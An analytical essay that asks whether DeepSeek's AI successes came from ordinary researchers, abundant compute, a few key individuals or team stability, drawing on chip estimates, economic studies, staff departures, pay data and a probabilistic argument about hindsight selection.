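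Estimates of DeepSeek's newer stock vary. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk his best guess was more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Amodei couldn't confirm that number, but he described the chips as a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion, and said the total was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He concluded that DeepSeek's resources were not much more limited than theirs.

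Liang, however, told Waves in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money had never been one. The fourfold efficiency gap he estimated also implies a real handicap, equal to a year of progress at the rate Amodei gives.

In the 2026 transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, Liang tells investors that the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips, according to 虎嗅网's summary. That is an order of magnitude less than the leading American level. It may still be consistent with Patel's figure of 50,000 two years earlier if many of those chips were H20s, a weakened model with roughly a seventh of the H100's training speed. If 30,000 of the 50,000 were H20s, the whole stock would equal about 24,000 H100s. This split is only an illustration, but it shows why the number of chips is a poor measure of research compute.

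DeepSeek has not published how much compute it uses for experiments, but even by the lowest estimate it had enough to test a great many ideas, so it is a bad example of clever people doing without hardware. Compute also helps to explain why DeepSeek got ahead of other Chinese start-ups, though it can't easily explain why the company got ahead of China's technology giants, which had at least as many chips. Liang made a similar point in 2024, when he said that if more investment meant more innovation, the big companies would already have all the innovation.

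### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

According to the summary of the transcript, Liang also said that the talent gap between China and the United States is fundamentally a gap in compute, because Chinese researchers get to run fewer experiments. If he is right, ability depends partly on hardware, since researchers develop good judgement by trying things and seeing them fail, and each failed experiment uses chip-hours. This is plausible, but the summary gives no evidence for it.

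Economists have tried to measure whether a laboratory with fewer chips can compensate with more research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute in producing algorithmic progress. When this elasticity is high, researchers can replace chips fairly easily, for example by designing experiments more carefully or running them on small models. When it is zero, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

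Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how the companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more strongly companies should have shifted towards it. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and chips substitute for each other very well. But models have also grown, so an experiment near the size of the best current model has become more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

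These two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too limited to choose between them. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and DeepSeek appears only for 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. They also treated all labour as equally good, so their model can't show whether one exceptional researcher saves more chips than ten average ones.

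Other economic work doesn't settle the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assumed as a compromise that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With those weights, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute would need 6.6 times as much effective labour to keep pace. DeepSeek's team was too small to supply that through headcount alone. It would have needed much abler people, or it could have run fewer experiments by building on results that others had already produced. The record of V3 and R1 suggests that it built on others' results at least to some extent.

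The most recent evidence from an American laboratory seems to favour ideas over hardware, though with caveats. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do, but also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is at most about 30 times as many as V3 took. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter points out that the largest models could be exceptions.

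Kaplan's two statements are consistent if research compute is counted separately from the final training run. At V3's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so such a run would take less than 2 percent of one quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but even a tenth of the rest would pay for several experiments as large as that run. Most of Anthropic's recent gains may have come from better algorithms, but the company had an enormous amount of hardware for finding them.

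## Whether a few people inside the team did most of the work

DeepSeek's researchers could all have been unknown when they joined and still have contributed very unequally. Three hypotheses about where AI progress comes from lead to different expectations for the company:

| Hypothesis | What one would expect at DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Progress needs established stars | A team without stars would make few large algorithmic gains |
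| A few very able people, famous or not, produce most progress | The important ideas would come from a handful of people, and losing them would hurt |
| Many competent researchers with enough compute produce it | Ideas would come from all over the team, leavers would be easy to replace, and rivals with similar recruits and as many chips would do as well |

The star hypothesis fits the evidence poorly, since a team with hardly any famous members made real improvements. Choosing between the other two hypotheses is harder, because both allow a laboratory without stars to succeed. DeepSeek got ahead of China's technology giants, which had both competent researchers and compute, and this is an obvious problem for the idea that those are enough. But the giants may have used their people and chips badly, in which case they lacked good organisation, not ability.

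### Where the ideas came from

The best-documented case is multi-head latent attention, the method that shrank V2's cache. Waves had heard that it began as a young researcher's personal interest, and asked Liang about it. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang replied that the researcher had summarised how attention mechanisms were evolving and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team to make the idea work, which took several months.

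In a note on this passage, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk argued that algorithmic innovation is fundamentally different from making semiconductors, where people need a doctorate and years in industry before they are much use. He wrote that in AI, "a really sharp and hungry 20something" can push the frontier. He compared the story to Alec Radford's early work on OpenAI's GPT models and to the career of Sholto Douglas. The researcher Noam Brown had said that Douglas, after only a year and a half in the field, was one of the most important people behind the success of Google's Gemini.

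Schneider makes a good case that experience isn't needed, but his examples are young people who mattered a great deal, so they support the hypothesis that a few very able people did most of the work. They are also examples of success, and people rarely write about a talented 24-year-old whose new attention mechanism didn't work.

The attention story fits either hypothesis. One person, whom Liang didn't name, had the idea, and a team spent months on work without which the idea would have been worth little. To divide the credit, we would have to know whether a colleague would soon have had a similar idea, and whether an ordinary team could have made it work.

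DeepSeek's author lists don't show who did most of the work either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the model released that April, lists about 270 researchers and engineers alphabetically by first name, so someone who designed the model's attention mechanism would get the same credit as someone who spent a week fixing a data-loading program. The Key Team's members appear on every main paper, but that mainly shows that they stayed at DeepSeek.

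Individual researchers go uncredited partly because of company policy. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked investor meeting of 2026, describes Liang as carefully shaping how people talk about the company, repeatedly praising teamwork and not glorifying particular researchers. He may well mean the praise, but a company worried about poaching also has a good reason not to tell its rivals which of its 270 researchers matter most.

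### Liang as researcher, manager and funder

Arguments about star talent usually focus on employees and tend to leave out the founder. In 2024, industry insiders and DeepSeek researchers told Waves that Liang was unusual in combining skill at building computing systems and designing models with the ability to mobilise resources. They thought he knew the technical details better than frontline researchers. He was said to spend his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions.

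Employees who praise their boss to a journalist may be biased, but there is other evidence of Liang's part in the research. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* reported that he was one of 15 authors on a February 2025 paper about sparse attention, in which a model reads only selected parts of a long text. 字母AI (2026), a Chinese technology column, reported in *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？* that he was the corresponding author, the person who answers for a paper, both on that paper and on the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. The first author of the sparse attention paper was Yuan Jingyang, a Peking University doctoral student interning at DeepSeek. Laboratories often make the senior person the corresponding author, so Liang's position shows that he was involved, but not that the ideas were his.

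Chi Yu, a former intern, gave Yang a more specific account. Chi said that at weekly meetings Liang kept asking about the technical details he thought important. In reinforcement learning, which was new to Liang, he let the researchers follow their own ideas first. Chi portrays him as a research manager with good judgement who knew when to leave people alone.

Liang also supplied the hardware. According to Yang, High-Flyer spent nearly 200 million yuan on its first computing cluster around 2020 and about a billion yuan on a second one two years later. Liang had started buying before ChatGPT's success led other companies to do the same. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that when DeepSeek took outside money in June 2026, Liang contributed about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. Yang adds that the outside investors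 got no voting rights.

Liang wasn't a star researcher in the sense used here, because his reputation in 2023 came from finance, so premise 1 still holds. But he is probably the best candidate for an individual on whom the company's progress depended, since he chose the staff, decided which ideas got more resources and paid for the chips. 字母AI warns that if his technical judgement goes wrong, nobody at the company can correct it. We can't measure how much he mattered, because DeepSeek has never had to work without him.

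### What happened when people left

Other people did leave, and their departures are a partial test of how easily DeepSeek could replace them. Feng Yuchen (冯雨晨, 2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody from DeepSeek starts a company"), gives the dates and destinations of the best-known four:

| Researcher | Part played at DeepSeek | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | Early member | Head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory, November 2025 |
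| Wang Bingxuan | Core author of the first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan model team, late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | Head of work on models that handle images as well as text | Chief scientist of DeepRoute, a self-driving company, January 2026 |
| Guo Daya | Core contributor to V3 and R1 | One of the heads of AI agents at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, April 2026 |

Luo doesn't really belong with the others, because she left DeepSeek long before she joined Xiaomi. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* already marks her as having left the team, but KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counts a move to Xiaomi among the losses since mid-2025. If we judge by V3 and R1, DeepSeek did well enough after she left, or at least while she was leaving.

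The ten departures in KrASIA's headline are the people DeepSeek marked with an asterisk in V4's author list. They include Wang, Ruan and Guo, and 字母AI notes that between them they covered four of the company's main lines of research: base models, reasoning, multimodal models and reading text from images. DeepSeek still released V4, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company could do without them.

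But DeepSeek lists these ten people as authors because they contributed to V4, so V4 can't show what the company could do without their work. At least two of them, Jun Ran and Junlong Li, had already left when DeepSeek published the report on its previous model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), in December. Either work on V4 had begun before they left, or V4 used something they had made for an earlier project. Four others have no asterisk in the December list, so they probably left within five months of V4's release, and Guo started at ByteDance the month it came out.

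Even a researcher who cut all ties with DeepSeek would still influence its work through the code, the records of failed experiments and the colleagues they had worked with. The V4 team put its model three to six months behind the best models, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, but American laboratories had more compute, so there is no way to tell how much of that gap came from the departures.

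The report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), provides a fairer test, since none of the ten is on its list of researchers. In DeepSeek's own tests, the new model solved 74.2 percent of the problems on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 54.4 percent for the earlier V4-Flash and 62.7 percent for V4-Pro, the larger model in the V4 family. On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it scored 39.1, below V4-Pro's 42.7. The remaining team could still improve its models, at least over five months. But by then DeepSeek had hired many more people, and the new model extended V4's design, so it still contained the leavers' work.

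Chi's case may be more informative than any of these. He was the company's only specialist in reinforcement learning when he arrived in 2023, but he left after a year, and DeepSeek released R1 about six months later. The colleagues who had joined his work had months to learn from him before he left. So DeepSeek could replace him by mid-2024, but it might not have been able to in the autumn of 2023. Judging people's importance only by what happens after they leave will miss cases where someone was essential at the start of a project but became replaceable later.

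The ten asterisks are also a poor measure of how many people left. DeepSeek's reports use them only for people who worked on the model that report describes, and three of the people marked in the V3.2 report don't appear in V4's list. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed laboratory in a year, but it doesn't give Seed's size, so we can't tell whether Seed lost a larger share of its staff than DeepSeek did.

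### What rivals paid, and what Liang was afraid of losing

Other companies paid a lot for DeepSeek's researchers, which suggests that they were hard to replace. 字母AI reports that Xiaomi hired Luo for a salary of about ten million yuan ($1.4 million). It also reports that pay for new graduates in ByteDance's Top Seed scheme rose from about 1.5 million yuan in 2024 to between 3 and 5 million in 2025, and to more than 6 million for some posts in 2026. ChinaTechNews puts the highest packages in the Chinese industry at 20 million yuan ($2.8 million).

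Companies evidently believe that some researchers are worth far more than others. They can believe this without believing in geniuses, because a modest difference in ability becomes worth a very large salary as laboratories spend more on compute. A researcher who saves 2 percent on a $170 million training run saves $3.4 million, which is more than the highest of these packages. On V3's $5.6 million run, the same improvement would save $112,000. A rival that hires from DeepSeek may also be paying for the person's knowledge of DeepSeek's methods, which would be valuable even if the person were of average ability.

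DeepSeek answered with share options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Yang says options had been hard to value while the company had no outside investors and no plan to list its shares. An AI entrepreneur told him that DeepSeek didn't need so much money just to train models, and people in the industry guessed that the real pressure came from the competition for staff. According to Feng Yuchen, important and long-serving employees now have substantial options in a company of a few hundred people worth more than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion).

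Feng Yuchen also writes that news of departures has been rare since the first funding round, but some departures may have gone unreported. DeepSeek marked nine more people as having left in the V4.1-Flash report, and at least seven of them had no asterisk in V4's list a few months earlier. This doesn't show that the options failed, because some may have left before the options arrived and others may have been interns finishing their placements.

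Liang's strongest reported remarks to investors were about retention. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, collects 52 remarks from the meeting. In one, he calls the team's stability the only thing he cannot compromise on, and a very large risk, though one that the funding had done much to reduce. He also reportedly said that if he can keep the team stable, he will certainly achieve AGI, meaning AI that matches human abilities in general. These remarks come from the same unconfirmed meeting as the one about "very ordinary people", and he had an obvious reason to explain to investors why so much of the company's value should go to the staff.

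A man who calls his researchers ordinary can still have good reason to fear losing them, because a team that stays together has a value beyond that of its individual members. Suppose that ten engineers each understand one part of the software that trains a model. If one leaves, the other nine can teach a replacement. If five leave in the same month, the replacements have nobody to learn from, and the next training run may be months late.

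This seems close to Liang's view. In 2024 he told Waves that DeepSeek's protection against competitors was its team, which accumulated know-how as it worked and formed a culture capable of innovation. In elsewhere's collection, he says that China has no lack of talent and that shortages of a particular kind of researcher never last. Chi took a similar view, telling Yang that everyone at DeepSeek was on the same rocket and that it couldn't do without any of them.

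The three hypotheses leave out a fourth possibility, that a few people inside the team did most of the work. A stable team could still depend on two or three exceptional people, and it would then have even more reason to keep everyone else, because exceptional people like good colleagues. One way to test whether individuals or the team mattered more would be to follow the people who left. If individuals mattered more, models at their new employers, such as Tencent and Xiaomi, should improve more than expected. If the team mattered more, the leavers should achieve less without their old colleagues. But Wang, Ruan and Guo each joined an organisation with its own researchers and chips, and by autumn 2026 they had been there for a year at most.

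### Whether the case generalises

Premise 4 is that we can generalize from DeepSeek's experience to AI research as a whole. People usually compare DeepSeek with Meta, which did almost the opposite. In 2025 Meta formed a new "superintelligence" laboratory and recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them packages worth more than $100 million. It has not overtaken the leading laboratories since. In September 2026, DeepSeek's researchers named one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI as examples of top-tier models. The absence of a Meta model is only slight evidence that Meta is behind, because they didn't name a Google model either.

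The comparison with Meta is weak evidence. Meta recruited stars because its models had disappointed, so it was already behind when they arrived and might be further behind without them. The recruits had to learn a new company's systems and work with people they hadn't chosen while Meta was reorganising its research. Poor results could have come from hiring stars or from disrupting a stable team. Chi, who later worked at Meta as an intern, told Yang that Meta put more emphasis on individual heroism than DeepSeek did. This is one intern's impression, but if he is right, the companies also differed in culture, and comparing just two companies can't separate all these causes.

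DeepSeek also had help from star researchers it never hired. V4's bibliography includes two papers that Noam Shazeer, one of the best-known researchers in the field, wrote alone. The first, from 2019, is about making attention more efficient by shrinking what the model stores, and the second, from 2020, is about improving another part of each layer. The citations don't show how much DeepSeek relied on either paper, but a company can do without famous staff more easily when famous researchers elsewhere publish their methods.

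Another problem is that commentators mostly picked DeepSeek after it had succeeded. Suppose a laboratory without stars has a 0.01 chance of success if stars are nearly essential, and a 0.1 chance if they aren't. If someone names one such laboratory in advance and it succeeds, that result is strong evidence that stars aren't nearly essential, because it is 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10 times as likely if they aren't.

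Now suppose that there are 20 such laboratories, each with an independent chance, and commentators wait to see whether any of them succeeds. The chance of at least one success is:

- if stars are nearly essential, 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18
- if they aren't, 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The ratio is now only about 4.8. Someone who began with even odds would be 83 percent confident that stars aren't essential, instead of 91 percent. With 100 laboratories the ratio would be about 1.6, because at least one success would be likely whether or not stars are essential.

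The ratio also depends on how many laboratories failed. If exactly one of the 20 succeeded, it also falls to about 1.6, because we would expect two successes if each had a 0.1 chance. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has counted the laboratories without stars that tried and failed. DeepSeek wasn't chosen purely in hindsight, since Clark and Waves noticed it in 2024, before V3 and R1, but they noticed it because V2 had already done well. DeepSeek's success is therefore some evidence that a laboratory doesn't need stars, but it is weaker evidence than the story makes it seem.

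The same calculation gives no evidence on whether success depends on a few very able people or many competent ones. If a laboratory without stars has a 0.1 chance of success under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, whether or not someone named DeepSeek in advance.
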